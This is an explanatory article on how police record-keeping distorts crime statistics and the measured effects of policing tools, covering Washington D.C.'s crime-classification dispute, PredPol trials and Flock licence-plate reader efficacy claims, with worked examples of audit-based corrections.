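The dispute in Washington was over how much violent crime had fallen. Marimon's *Reported Violent Gun Crime Trends* gives police counts of 5,336 violent crimes in 2023, 3,467 in 2024 and 2,473 in 2025, a drop of 35% followed by one of 29%.

In May 2025 the Washington, D.C., police department suspended Michael Pulliam, a district commander, over changes to crime data. He denied wrongdoing. According to *Assessing Claims About the Reliability of D.C. Crime Data* (2025), the chairman of the police union said that a lieutenant or captain would arrive at the scene of a felony and direct officers to report a lesser offence. In August President Donald Trump declared a crime emergency, took temporary control of the department and sent in the National Guard. He called the city's figures "phony", and federal prosecutors and a Republican-led House committee opened investigations.

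Almost everyone who then spoke about the figures had a stake in them. The administration needed crime to be high to justify the intervention, while the city wanted to show that it was falling. Yet *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025), by the House Oversight Committee's Democratic staff, points out that Trump himself had used police data in May 2025 to say that crime in Washington was down 25%. In December the FBI director used the same department's data to show that crime was still falling.

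Officers had begun relabelling thefts well before the federal dispute. According to court records cited by the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, a senior officer in the department's Fourth District asked a captain in April 2018 to find a solution to thefts that were driving up the district's statistics. The captain responded by recording shoplifting and other thefts as "taking property without right", an offence that the daily crime report does not track. In March 2019 another captain emailed officers asking them to reclassify minor thefts in the same way. A sergeant, Charlotte Djossou, reported the practice to internal affairs, sued the department in 2020 and settled in August 2025.

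### The testimony of eight commanders

*Leadership Breakdown* (2025), by the House Oversight Committee's majority staff, appeared on 14 December, six days after the police chief, Pamela Smith, announced her resignation. The staff had interviewed the seven acting district commanders and the suspended one. The report identifies them by letter to protect them from retaliation.

Some commanders said they now had to tell their superiors about any incident likely to enter one of the nine public categories before anyone classified it. Commander A reported a shooting that hit nobody as an assault with a dangerous weapon, which is a public category. A superior said it sounded like "endangerment with a firearm", which is not one. Commander A asked whether this was a question or an order, and learned that an executive assistant chief had decided on the lesser offence.

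Commander B noticed burglary calls that had been recorded as unlawful entry and theft. In a typical case, the residents had come home to find the door open and the television gone. Both labels are accurate, but together the two offenses amount to burglary, and the public figures do not include unlawful entry.

Commanders also described Smith's crime briefings, held in person twice a week and by video three times a week. After about 13 robberies in one spree, Smith called Commander E to the front and asked how the commander could have let them happen. Commander A recalled a threat to replace Commander E with someone who could control crime in the district. Commander D said colleagues feared a transfer if their numbers rose. These briefings raised the reward for a low count, and a superior could reclassify an offence with one phone call.

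The report has weaknesses as evidence. The committee's staff chose the extracts and published the report before interviewing Smith or any assistant chief. They had not released the full transcripts when the Democratic staff replied. In a letter reported by Newsday (2025), Mayor Muriel Bowser said that two commanders had supplied 20 of the report's 22 block quotations criticising Smith's management.

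The House Oversight Committee Democratic staff answered five days later with other extracts from the same interviews. All eight commanders said crime had fallen since 2023. Commander D denied feeling pressure to choose less serious offences, and Commander F denied even indirect pressure to use the new intermediate offences. Four commanders described the daily figures as a good or fairly accurate picture of crime.

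Part of the disagreement is about what officers would have written before the new offences existed. The majority staff treat endangerment with a firearm as a way to avoid recording an assault. Commander D thought that most of these incidents would once have been recorded as unlawful discharge of a weapon, which carries a lower penalty. If so, the new label often makes the record more serious. Commander C said that felony assault had never covered attacks with dangerous weapons, so using that label could not have reduced the number of such attacks recorded. Both sides may be describing real cases, and only comparing the written accounts with the labels could show which kind was more common.

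Commander B also described a reason to record crime accurately. The chief sends officers where the figures are high, so a commander who hides crime may lose officers to another district. But a humiliating briefing comes within days, before any officers are lost. Commander B had also told the committee about the misclassified burglaries, so this testimony supports part of each side's case.

### Prosecutors and the internal investigation

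The office of Jeanine Pirro, the US Attorney for Washington and a Trump appointee, reviewed nearly 6,000 police reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. Newsday reports that the office concluded officers had misclassified a significant number of reports, making crime look lower than it was. Prosecutors charged nobody. Fox 5 DC's *MPD crime data reportedly skewed amid 'culture of coercive fear'* quotes a draft of 10 December that mainly blamed the fear Smith created, but also recorded witnesses' accounts of deliberate downgrading in earlier years.

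The Democratic staff found figures in the same draft that weaken the most serious allegation. Prosecutors identified only six wrong uses of endangerment with a firearm, and in their view none of the six should have been classified as assault with a dangerous weapon. They found ten cases classified as aggravated assault that should have been. These numbers are very small compared with the thousands of violent crimes in the city's figures. But they cover only the reports that prosecutors reviewed, and nobody can extrapolate them to the whole city unless those reports were a random sample.

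The police department's own investigation produced the most specific evidence. Its 554-page report is not public, but The Washington Times (2026) described its contents in May. Investigators found that Pulliam had reclassified 157 offences. Pulliam said the changes were for accuracy. A captain had downgraded 360 theft reports to taking property without right. The captain admitted mislabelling crimes and attributed it to "extreme pressure and maltreatment from command staff" at briefings. According to the Washington Examiner, the commander of the Second District was also accused of reclassifying 390 thefts in the same way. The 360 and 390 thefts may overlap.

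Investigators also found frequent misclassification of burglaries and assaults with a dangerous weapon in the Seventh District. A lieutenant who worked there told them that everyone knew the district was "cooking the books" and that its fall in crime came from downgrading. This is one officer's judgement and does not include a count of the reports involved.

The investigation linked 19 officers to misconduct. Fields (2026) reported in *13 D.C. officers placed on leave in crime statistics investigation* that interim chief Jeffery Carroll had put 13 officers on leave. The department moved to dismiss them. In a letter of 28 April, the House Oversight Committee (2026) had already asked for the final memorandum and all documents on the resulting discipline. In late July, NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting* described the dismissals as proposals, with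 long disciplinary proceedings still to come. By then the inspector general had also reported that around 2013 the department closed its independent unit for checking classifications.

### Pressure and orders

Several inquiries, run by people with different political interests, support the claim that some commanders were under severe pressure over published crime figures. A captain's admission also shows that this pressure led to specific false classifications. Other changes to classifications, including Pulliam's, are still disputed because the people who made them say they were correct.

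It is less clear whether the chief ordered any of it. In its April letter, the House committee wrote that Smith had "pressured and at times directed" commanders to manipulate data. The published testimony is stronger evidence of pressure than of direction. In the clearest case of an instruction, Commander A heard the decision from a superior, who attributed it to an executive assistant chief. According to NOTUS, the internal investigators did not find that Smith had personally told anyone to misclassify a crime. Smith did not speak to the investigators and has repeatedly denied authorising or supporting manipulation.

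As with the schedulers in Phoenix, pressure can lead people to falsify records without an order from the top, so the figures would be no more accurate if nobody had given one. Who gave an instruction matters to a disciplinary panel, but people who use the data need to know which categories were affected and when.

### How much of Washington's fall was real

If violence had not fallen at all between 2023 and 2024, officers would have had to keep an extra 1,869 violent crimes out of the 2024 count, or about five a day, to produce the recorded fall. The individual counts that have become public are far smaller, and most concern theft, which is not in the violent crime total. They are much stronger evidence that officers altered theft figures than that the fall in violence was invented.

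The department also reports crimes to the FBI, and WTOP's *Multiple high-ranking DC police leaders placed on leave after crime stats probe* cites the police union's claim that the FBI data showed a rise of nearly 2% in violent crime in 2024. Unlike the department, the FBI counts each victim of a violent crime, uses its own definitions and includes incidents recorded by other agencies in the city. For example, a pepper-spray attack may be a simple assault under Washington's law but an aggravated assault under the FBI's rules.

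Different counting rules can easily explain different totals, but they explain opposite trends only if the mix of crimes or the way officers label them also changed. A shift from charges of assault with a dangerous weapon to felony assault could produce opposite trends, because a case labelled felony assault may drop out of the local public count of violent crime but still count as aggravated assault for the FBI. The shift might reflect gaming or proper use of felony assault, the newer offence. The Democratic staff say that the federal and local figures both show a decline from the 2023 peak, which could be true by 2025 even if the federal count barely moved in 2024.

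In *Assessing Claims About the Reliability of D.C. Crime Data*, Jeff Asher, a crime analyst who compiles data from police forces across the country, wrote that the city's public data probably overstated the decline in crime, but he saw no similar problem in its reporting to the FBI. Recorded robberies had fallen fairly evenly across the districts, which suggested to Asher that no single district commander was responsible, though he could not say for certain. He also noted that when police forces under-report crime, the cause is usually innocent. Discrepancies between cities' own figures and FBI data are common, and the Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank, left the aggravated assault figures of 19 out of 42 cities out of one report because they differed too much from FBI data.

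Homicides are much harder to downgrade, because a death also leaves medical records and usually attracts reporters. Asher found that Washington's murder figures nearly matched those the city sent to the FBI and followed the trends in the Gun Violence Archive and the city health department's data on firearm injuries.

| Measure in Washington | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crime, police count | 2023 to 2024 | −35% |
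| Homicides | 2023 to 2024 | −32% |
| Violent crime, police count | 2024 to 2025 | −29% |
| Homicides | 2024 to 2025, with two weeks of 2025 left | −31% |
| Firearm injuries in hospital data | January to October, 2024 to 2025 | −33% |

Over the two years, recorded violent crime fell by 54% and homicides by about 53%. The hospital data on firearm injuries, which Bowser cited in her letter to the committee, also show a fall. The homicide and hospital figures make it very likely that serious violence fell substantially. They are weaker evidence about assaults without guns, which seldom kill anyone and do not appear in the hospital data. Homicides can also fall faster than other violence if shootings become rarer while fights do not. A moderate exaggeration of the fall in assaults would therefore be consistent with all of these numbers.

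The figures in the Council on Criminal Justice's *Crime in Washington, DC* (2026) give a reason to suspect a change in how police classified assaults. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, homicides in Washington fell by 41%, robberies by 20% and carjackings by 63%, but recorded aggravated assaults rose by 45% and gun assaults by 13%. In the other cities with data, aggravated assaults fell by 2% on average.

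The Council does not explain the rise. Officers may have stopped downgrading assaults once investigators began to read their reports. The department also introduced compulsory training in crime classification in February 2026. If the true number of assaults was the same in both periods and officers recorded all of them in 2026, the 2025 count included only 1 ÷ 1.45, or 69%, of assaults, and nearly a third were missing. If assaults fell, as homicides did, an even larger share was missing in 2025.

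But assaults may really have increased, or extra patrols may have brought more of them to the police's attention. A random sample of assault reports from both periods could help separate these explanations. Readers who did not know each report's year would classify it from the written account alone, and the police department would then compare their answers with the recorded offences. Hospital records of knife wounds and serious beatings would be another check, because doctors treat those injuries however the police classify the assault.

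## How changes in record-keeping pass for effects of the tool

Suppose Washington's police had started using a new AI tool in January 2026. Recorded aggravated assaults over the next six months would have been 45% higher than a year earlier, so the tool would have looked harmful, even if officers had only stopped downgrading assaults to lesser offenses. A tool introduced just as downgrading began would have looked effective, even if it had nothing to do with the drop in recorded assaults.

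### The recording rate

If people report C crimes to the police in a year and the police record a share r of them, recorded crime is R = rC. With a 0 for the year before the tool and a 1 for the year after, the apparent effect of the tool is

R₁/R₀ − 1 = r₁C₁/(r₀C₀) − 1

If C does not change, this becomes r₁/r₀ − 1, and record-keeping accounts for the entire effect. Realistic values of r come from England and Wales, where the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, audits samples of reported crimes. HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?* puts the national recording rate at 80.5% in 2014 and 94.8% in 2023–25. The rates for Kent and Sussex come from *What we found*, part of a review of police data by the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog.

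| Force | Recording rate before | Recording rate after | Apparent change in crime if C is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 80.5% | 94.8% | +17.8% |
| Hypothetical force | 94.8% | 86.4% | −8.9% |
| Kent | 83.6% | 96.7% | +15.7% |
| Sussex | 94.6% | 85.6% | −9.5% |

The hypothetical force's recording rate falls from the national average to 86.4%, which was Nottinghamshire's rate in the 2021–22 inspections. Sussex's rate did fall that far between 2016 and the same round of inspections. If Sussex had bought a crime-prevention tool during that time, it could have announced a fall in crime of nearly a tenth even if the tool had prevented none. Kent improved its recording over a similar period, so the same tool would have seemed ineffective there.

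The national figure of 17.8% is only an illustration. The Office for Statistics Regulation warns that the recording rules changed in 2023, so the latest rates are not comparable with earlier ones. If new rules no longer require a separate record for some reports, the recording rate rises even when police record no more crimes. But according to the same review, better recording did contribute to the rise in recorded crime between 2015 and 2020.

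C can also mislead, because it counts only the crimes that victims report. If V crimes happen and victims report a share q of them, then R = rqV. Police forces often try to win the public's confidence, and greater confidence raises q, so a successful programme can seem to increase crime. *Surveying Residential Burglaries* (2012), a case study of local crime measurement, therefore finds no basis for treating the errors in police data as random. Measuring q takes a survey of victims, because an audit of police records can measure only r.

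### When a comparison group cancels the error

A deployer can compare the area that has the tool with one that does not. Suppose people consistently report 1,000 crimes a year in the tool's area and 2,000 in the comparison area, and the police at first record 90% of these reports in both.

| Recording rate in the second year | Tool's area | Comparison area | Apparent effect of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
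| 82% in both areas | 900 to 820 (−8.9%) | 1,800 to 1,640 (−8.9%) | None |
| 82% in the tool's area only | 900 to 820 (−8.9%) | 1,800 to 1,800 | −8.9% |
| 95% in the tool's area only | 900 to 950 (+5.6%) | 1,800 to 1,800 | +5.6% |

When the rate changes equally in both areas, as it might after a force replaces its records system, the error cancels in a comparison of percentages but not of counts. In the first row, recorded crime fell by 80 in one area and 160 in the other, so an analyst who compared the drops in counts would conclude that the tool had added 80 crimes.

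The comparison fails when only one area's recording rate changes, a problem statisticians call differential measurement error. A pilot can lower the rate in the tool's area by giving the local commander a reason to want lower numbers, while commanders elsewhere carry on as before. The rate can also rise there alone, for example if extra patrols make officers more thorough about writing reports. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on risk assessment tools in criminal justice, notes that officials may treat people differently once a tool has labelled them high-risk, so the label can change the data.

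Atlanta's police tried the crime-prediction software PredPol in two zones in 2013. According to *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a review by the R Street Institute, a think tank, crime fell by 8% and 9% in those zones and rose in the zones without the software, and the department then adopted it across the city. If the share of crimes that were recorded in the two zones had dropped from 90% to 82%, recorded crime would have fallen by about 9% even with no change in actual crime. There is no evidence that this happened in Atlanta, but readers could not tell from the published percentages if it had.

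Randomisation alone does not correct this error. The force would also have to keep officers from knowing which area has the tool, as drug trials keep patients from knowing which treatment they are getting. A force can do this with a patrol map, which looks the same whether or not the tool drew it, but not with software that officers operate themselves.

### Records that train the tool and score it

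Predictive policing software makes the problem worse because it also learns from the records. PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010. It adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks to divide a city into small boxes and predict where crimes would happen next. The expected rate of crime in a box at time t is

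λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's long-run crime rate. Each earlier crime in the box, at time tᵢ, adds a risk that fades at speed ω, and θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off. The software estimated μ, θ and ω from the previous 365 days of police reports, then listed the boxes with the highest rates for officers to patrol.

Suppose residents report 30 burglaries a year in box A and 20 in box B, but police record 60% of them in A and 95% in B. The records then contain 18 burglaries in A and 19 in B, so the software ranks B higher. If nothing changes the next year, the records again show more burglaries in B, and the prediction appears correct. A would still rank higher if police recorded the same share in both boxes, but when recording rates differ between places, testing the prediction against records with the same gap repeats the error.

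Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, identified 13 American jurisdictions that developed or used predictive policing at a time when official investigations or court settlements documented corrupt, biased or unlawful policing. In nine of them, the software had access to data from the period of abuse, and the evidence on the other four was inconclusive. Richardson and colleagues found no evidence that any vendor independently checked the police records it used.

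The study shows that bad data was available, but not how much it changed the predictions. Secrecy about the systems usually kept the researchers from finding out more. The study also mentions the 14,000 serious assaults that Los Angeles police misrecorded as minor, an error that emerged only after the department had started to work with PredPol. Nobody has shown that those records entered the software, and PredPol's trials in the city predicted only burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

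PredPol excluded drug offences and traffic citations because records of them depend heavily on where officers choose to look. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) demonstrated the problem in 300 simulated runs of one year each, retraining PredPol's model on incidents that officers discovered where it had sent them. In one comparison of two areas, the busier one should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but the model's share varied widely between runs and did not settle there. Correcting the incident data for this effect kept the share close to the right value. Burglary reports come mostly from victims, so this loop affects them less, but officers still decide how to classify them.

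### PredPol's own trials

The most favourable evidence for PredPol comes from people with a stake in it. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared the software with police crime analysts in Los Angeles and Kent, England. Two of the seven authors had founded PredPol, three sat on its board of advisers, and the other two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. The paper discloses the ties to the company.

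For each shift, the software and an analyst separately chose 20 boxes, each 150 metres square. The researchers first compared their accuracy when officers were not using the boxes, so that patrols could not affect the result. In the Southwest Division of Los Angeles, the software's boxes contained 4.7% of recorded crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1%. Randomly chosen boxes would have contained 1.0%. The software was also more accurate than the analyst in both parts of Kent, by factors of 1.4 and 1.7.

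The researchers then tested whether patrolling the boxes reduced crime, over 510 days in three Los Angeles divisions. Each day, after both maps were ready, a random draw decided which one officers received. The maps looked alike, and officers, supervisors and commanders did not know there were two kinds, so nobody could record crimes differently on the software's days. Under-recording should have affected both kinds of day equally. Few trials of police technology protect so well against differences in recording between the conditions they compare, and this one's authors included the vendor's founders.

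The paper's best-known result, a 7.4% reduction in crime, relies little on that protection. Mohler and colleagues estimated it from the relationship between daily crime and the minutes officers spent in the boxes. On the software's days, 1,000 more minutes were associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, this comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4% of the 58 that the researchers estimated would occur without such patrols.

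The trial randomized which map officers used, but not how many minutes they spent in the boxes. Officers went there when they had time to spare. Busy days bring more crimes and leave less time for patrols, so days with more patrol time would have less crime even if patrols deterred nobody. The relationship was only half as strong on days when officers used the analysts' maps, which counts against this explanation, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

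The comparison that the draw does protect is between the days themselves, and the paper's own counts show almost no difference.

| Los Angeles division | Crimes per day with the software's map | Crimes per day with the analyst's map |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| North Hollywood | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Southwest | 8.4 | 8.4 |

With about 2,000 crimes on each side, chance could produce a difference of about 6% in either direction. The trial is therefore consistent with a modest benefit over the analysts' maps, but it does not demonstrate one. RAND, a research organisation, ran a randomised evaluation in Shreveport, Louisiana, of a different model that the police had built themselves. The evaluation found no meaningful drop in property crime, according to the R Street Institute.

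### Records of how officers used the tool

A deployer usually also records how much its staff used the tool. In March 2019 the LAPD Office of the Inspector General reviewed Los Angeles's data-driven programmes. One, Operation LASER, sent officers to zones with a history of violence and tracked the hours that police cars spent there. The department logged 138,498 hours in 2018, but 51% came from unmanned parked cars.

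Three divisions had drawn zones that included a police building, so cars in the station car park counted as patrols. These cars may have contributed up to a third of the year's patrol total. The department argued that even a parked police car deters crime. An analyst who found no effect in this data could not tell whether patrols had failed or had barely taken place.

Violent crime fell by 5% inside the zones and 4% outside them, and the inspector general could not control for other causes. MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime* reported that the same review concluded the department's data were inadequate for judging any specific programme's effect on crime. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that in October of that year, the president of the city's police commission was still asking the inspector general to monitor the predictive programme in order to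 evaluate it.

### An outside test in Plainfield

An outsider who wants to test such predictions also needs to know where officers went, because if they visit a box and no crime follows, either the prediction was wrong or the visit prevented the crime. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), an investigation by the news organisation The Markup, avoided this problem by using data from Plainfield, New Jersey, where officers had hardly used the software and there was therefore little deterrence to distort the result. Of the 38 police departments its reporters asked, only Plainfield supplied more than one day's usable patrol data.

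The reporters took 23,760 predictions from February to December 2018 and removed the 129 that coincided with a police visit. They counted a prediction as correct if a crime of the predicted type happened in the box during the shift. Fewer than 100 of the remaining 23,631 (under 0.5%) were correct. The success rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

These percentages are weaker evidence against the software than they look. It produced 80 predictions a day regardless of how much crime the town had. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) reports only 336 recorded crimes of the predicted types. If each crime could match just one prediction, the highest possible score would have been 1.4%.

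Mohler and colleagues had used a different measure, the share of crimes that fell inside a box. Plainfield's software scored 10% by that measure (34 of 336 crimes). The successful test in Southwest Los Angeles would have scored about 1% by The Markup's measure, since 46 crimes fell inside some 4,680 boxes. A vendor and a critic can therefore each pick the percentage that suits them. A fairer test compares the software with an analyst or with random boxes, as Mohler and colleagues did. The Markup judged Plainfield's software slightly better than throwing darts at a map but gave no score for random boxes.

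The reporters controlled the calculation but relied on the department's crime reports for the outcomes. They excluded late December because the number of reports fell sharply for no clear reason. An unrecorded robbery would have made a correct prediction look wrong. But only enormous under-recording would have changed the overall result, and a department that had lost interest in the software had no obvious reason to hide crimes because of it.

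The test contradicts the vendor's publicity. Geolitica's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes and loved "our successes", but department officials told The Markup they had never used the software to direct patrols.

### What became of predictive policing

PredPol and its direct rivals are mostly gone. Los Angeles ended LASER in 2019 and dropped PredPol in 2020. That same year, Santa Cruz, PredPol's home city, became the first city in the United States to ban predictive policing. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but told The Markup that it had not bought the crime-prediction code. SoundThinking had already acquired another prediction product, HunchLab, in 2018.

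The R Street Institute's July 2026 review finds that vendors now build prediction into wider products, which they market as "data fusion" or "real-time intelligence". This makes evaluation harder, because a force can't easily separate the effect of one feature from the rest. Rigorous evidence is also still scarce. A 2024 systematic review screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found only six that met its strongest standard.

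Some newer systems flag vehicles instead of places. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, describes a US Border Patrol programme that searches licence-plate-reader data for "suspicious" driving patterns and picks out cars for officers to stop. If the agency judged the programme by what officers find in those cars, the records would again depend on which cars the system picked, and would include few of the smugglers it missed.

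### Correcting the figure with a re-checked sample

A deployer can correct for changes in recording if someone else re-checks a random sample of its records from before and after the tool arrived. The two samples give estimates of r₀ and r₁, and the corrected change in reported crime is

C₁/C₀ = (R₁/R₀) × (r₀/r₁)

Each sample needs n = 1.96² × r(1 − r)/I² records, where I is the margin of error and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. If r is 0.9 and the margin is 2 percentage points, n is about 864. HMICFRS's *Victim service assessment* (2021) uses the same formula, adjusted for the size of the force, and aims for a margin of 3 points for all crime. The Nottinghamshire Police and Crime Commissioner's *Crime Data Integrity Inspection Assurance Report* describes an audit in which inspectors checked 1,352 reports and found that the force had recorded 87.3%, with a margin of 1.8 points.

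A margin of 2 points on a rate of 90% is a relative error of 2.2%. The correction uses two such rates, whose errors are independent and so combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives the corrected figure a relative error of about 3%.

Suppose recorded burglaries fall by 11%, from 9,000 to 8,010. If both samples show that 90% of reported burglaries were recorded, reported burglaries fell from 10,000 to 8,900, and the true fall lies between about 8% and 14%. If the second sample shows that only 81% were recorded, reported burglaries fell only to about 9,890, a change too small to distinguish from none.

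Two samples of 864 records are therefore enough to test an effect of 11%, which has been reported for licence-plate readers, but not one of 3%. Cutting the margin to 1.5% requires about 3,800 records in each sample. If the deployer also has a comparison area and suspects that record-keeping changed differently there, it needs samples from both areas in both periods. With 864 records in each of the four samples, the margin is about 4.4%. These margins cover only the audit and don't include chance variation in the number of crimes from year to year.

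Because unrecorded crimes leave no crime report, an auditor has to sample from calls and other first contacts with the police. HMICFRS's *Crime data integrity inspections* explains that a force may still have noted an unrecorded crime elsewhere, such as in an incident log, and that inspectors audit those logs. Many calls turn out not to involve a crime, so the sample must contain more incidents than the number of crimes the auditor needs. HMICFRS allows 1.4 violent incidents for each violent crime, so an auditor would need about 1,210 incidents to find 864 violent crimes.

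Even a sample of calls can miss crimes. HMICFRS draws its main sample from incidents whose initial code suggests a crime, and it leaves out reports made at police stations unless they make up at least 5% of a force's recorded crime. It separately checks some incidents that forces closed as antisocial behaviour against a particular person, and it found that forces had recorded only 51.9% of the crimes in them. A force could keep a high recording rate in the main sample while crimes went unrecorded in categories that auditors seldom check, so the sample should include some incidents from those categories.

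The auditor must also check that crimes were recorded under the right offence. If the efficacy figure concerns burglaries, r should be the share of reported burglaries that the police recorded as burglaries. Otherwise the correction will miss burglaries downgraded to lesser offences. Police also record some crimes that they should not, and the auditor needs to subtract these before dividing by r. HMICFRS does this nationally. Police recorded 5,309,536 crimes in the year to March 2025, about 2.3% of which should not have been recorded. Subtracting those and dividing by 0.948 gives an estimate of roughly 285,000 reported crimes missing from the record.

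An existing audit will rarely cover the right months. The Office for Statistics Regulation notes that HMICFRS inspects each force's recording every three to five years and examines only a recent three-month period. A force could therefore adopt a tool, report on it and expand its use between two inspections. But if the force keeps its call logs, an auditor can still draw the "before" sample after the tool is adopted.

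## Counting the cases in which a tool helped

An audit of the records can correct a comparison between two periods or two areas, but many published efficacy figures involve no comparison. They are attribution counts, which tally the cases in which someone said the tool had helped. Examples include a company crediting its cameras with 700,000 solved crimes and a police force adding up the arrests that followed facial recognition alerts.

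### What "helped" can mean

Whoever compiles an attribution count can choose almost any meaning of "helped", and nobody estimates how many of the cases the police would have solved anyway. If the tool helped in A cases and the police would have solved D of them without it, the tool added A − D solved cases, but the published figure is A.

In the burglary example, each half of the force solved 80 burglaries, one half with the tool and the other without it. If detectives at the stations with the tool had opened one of its flags in 30 of their 80 solved cases, the force could truthfully announce that the tool had helped to solve 30 burglaries, or 38% of those stations' total, although A − D was zero.

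Licence-plate readers leave even more room for interpretation. These cameras photograph passing vehicles, and officers search the stored plates or receive an alert when a stolen car goes by. Suppose a police force clears 1,000 cases in a year, which usually means it has arrested someone in each one.

| Meaning of "helped" | Cases | Share of cleared cases |
|---|---|---|
| A detective searched the plate database | 400 | 40% |
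| The search found the vehicle | 200 | 20% |
| The search gave the first lead to a suspect | 60 | 6% |
| The police would not have cleared the case otherwise | 20 | 2% |

An officer filling in a survey could honestly give any of the first three figures. Only the last figure measures the tool's effect, and no record shows it directly. Even the first can be hard to check. Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists and former police officers, write in City Journal that officers in one Missouri city explained 85% of their plate searches with a single word, and tied fewer than 3% to a criminal case.

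If officers record every case in which the tool played a part, the count is an upper limit on how many cases were solved because of it, though the tool may also have deterred some crimes. A count near zero therefore shows that the tool solved few cases, if any, while a large count is compatible with a large effect or none.

### Flock's 10%

Flock Safety, an Atlanta vendor, has license plate readers in more than 6,000 American communities. Its efficacy figures come from its police customers, who also have an interest in justifying their contracts. Flock Safety's *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* (2024) put the number of crimes solved using the company's technology at over 700,000 a year.

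Flock Safety explains its method in *How many crimes do automated license plate readers (ALPRs) solve anyway*. The company surveyed customers between April and June 2023, and 123 agencies gave answers detailed enough to use. It combined these answers with FBI data in a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once. It then estimated totals for all its customers.

Police1, a news site for officers, repeated a result from Flock's press release that one more camera per sworn officer was associated with a 9.1% higher clearance rate. For a department of 1,800 officers, that means 1,800 more cameras. Departments that buy many cameras may also have more money for detectives or laboratories, and a regression can adjust for these differences only if someone has measured them.

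Both authors worked for Flock, according to IPVM's *Flock exploiting the use of academics in study, reports 404 Media*, and they acknowledged the help of two academics. One of them, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, told 404 Media a month after the announcement, "I personally would have done things much differently" (*Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*). Nhan had since redirected further research on Flock because he found the information that police departments collect "too varied and incomplete" for meaningful statistics. This objection is serious because if each agency used its own definition of a crime solved with Flock, no later calculation could make their answers comparable.

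### The 20% in the Impact Census

Flock Safety's larger survey, *How Effective Is Flock?* (May 2026), draws on nearly 700 police agencies in 43 states. Agencies that formally tracked Flock-assisted cases reported counts, and the others estimated the share of their cleared cases in which Flock had helped. The headline figure, that Flock assisted in 20% of cleared cases in its customers' jurisdictions, starts from 307 agencies' estimates.

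Flock did not simply average them. It looked up each agency's clearances in FBI data and gave agencies with more clearances more weight. The weighted share is

P = Σ gᵢCᵢ / Σ Cᵢ

where gᵢ is agency i's guess and Cᵢ is the number of cases it cleared. Flock calls this "an objective basis for assessing overall impact". But the FBI data supply only C, and contain nothing about whether a plate reader played any part in a case. An example with three invented departments shows the consequence.

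| Department | Cases cleared (FBI) | Guess | Cases implied by the guess | Cases found by reading the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10,000 | 16% | 1,600 | 800 |
| Medium | 2,000 | 30% | 600 | 300 |
| Small | 500 | 60% | 300 | 150 |
| Total | 12,500 | 20% (weighted) | 2,500 | 1,250 (10%) |

A plain average of the three guesses would be 35%. Weighting them gives 20%, which is better because the large department handles most of the cases. But every department guessed twice the true share, so the weighted result is also twice the true share, and no one could tell this from the FBI's numbers. Weighting also makes the headline figure depend on a few people's guesses. If the respondent for the large department had guessed 26%, the total would have been 28%.

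Even the 10% in the files is only the share of clearances credited to the cameras. If the police would have cleared four-fifths of those 1,250 cases anyway, the cameras added 250 clearances, or 2% of the total.

Flock compared the agencies in its sample with its customers overall by population size and found no meaningful difference. Satisfied customers could still have been more willing to answer. The person who fills in the form may also be an officer who argued for the contract.

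The company's estimate of missing people found has the same problem. Flock scaled up agencies' reports in two ways, which gave totals of about 9,900 and 11,900 people found in a year. It then recalculated the totals 1,000 times with different random selections of agencies, got results from 8,000 to 19,600, and expressed confidence that the true number lay in that range. This procedure, called bootstrapping, shows how much the estimate depends on which agencies are in the sample. It cannot detect an error that most agencies share, such as counting people who would have come home on their own.

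The new headline figure is twice the old one, but it represents a smaller achievement. The 2024 figure was a share of all reported crime in the country, while the 2026 figure is a share of cleared cases in customers' areas. Flock says that those areas have at least 40% of national crime and that most reported crimes go unsolved. If police there cleared half of all reported crimes, and Flock helped in a fifth of those cases, it would have helped clear 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 4% of national crime, less than half of the earlier 10%. Differences in definition may account for part of the gap, since the 2024 survey left out minor offences and the 2026 figure excludes help that customers gave to neighbouring agencies.

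Flock's broadest claim is that its products supported about a million investigations in 2025. That number includes leads that solved nothing and assistance to other agencies, and it relies on several assumptions about crime and searches. In a footnote, Flock calls the figures "directional estimates rather than audited totals". Flock also says the estimate aligns with a 9.3% national fall in violent crime, but that figure covers places without its cameras and would fit a much smaller number of investigations equally well.

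### A comparison with other agencies

In a working paper, *Automated License Plate Readers, Vehicle Theft, and Clearance*, Mourtgos and Adams (2026) instead identified the month in which each of 216 agencies activated its first fixed camera. They then compared these agencies' monthly FBI data with those of about 1,800 others in the same population range.

Vehicle theft fell by about 11% in the year after activation, relative to the comparison agencies. Other property crime in the same places did not fall as much, so a general drop in crime or less diligent recording by those agencies is a less likely explanation.

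Clearances of vehicle theft rose by about 16%. Nationally, police cleared only 8.2% of vehicle thefts by arrest in 2023, so a 16% rise from that rate means about 13 more cleared cases per 1,000 thefts. The cameras cannot have caused all of the increase, because it began in the last months before they were activated. Mourtgos and Adams explain that departments often buy cameras as part of a broader push against vehicle theft.

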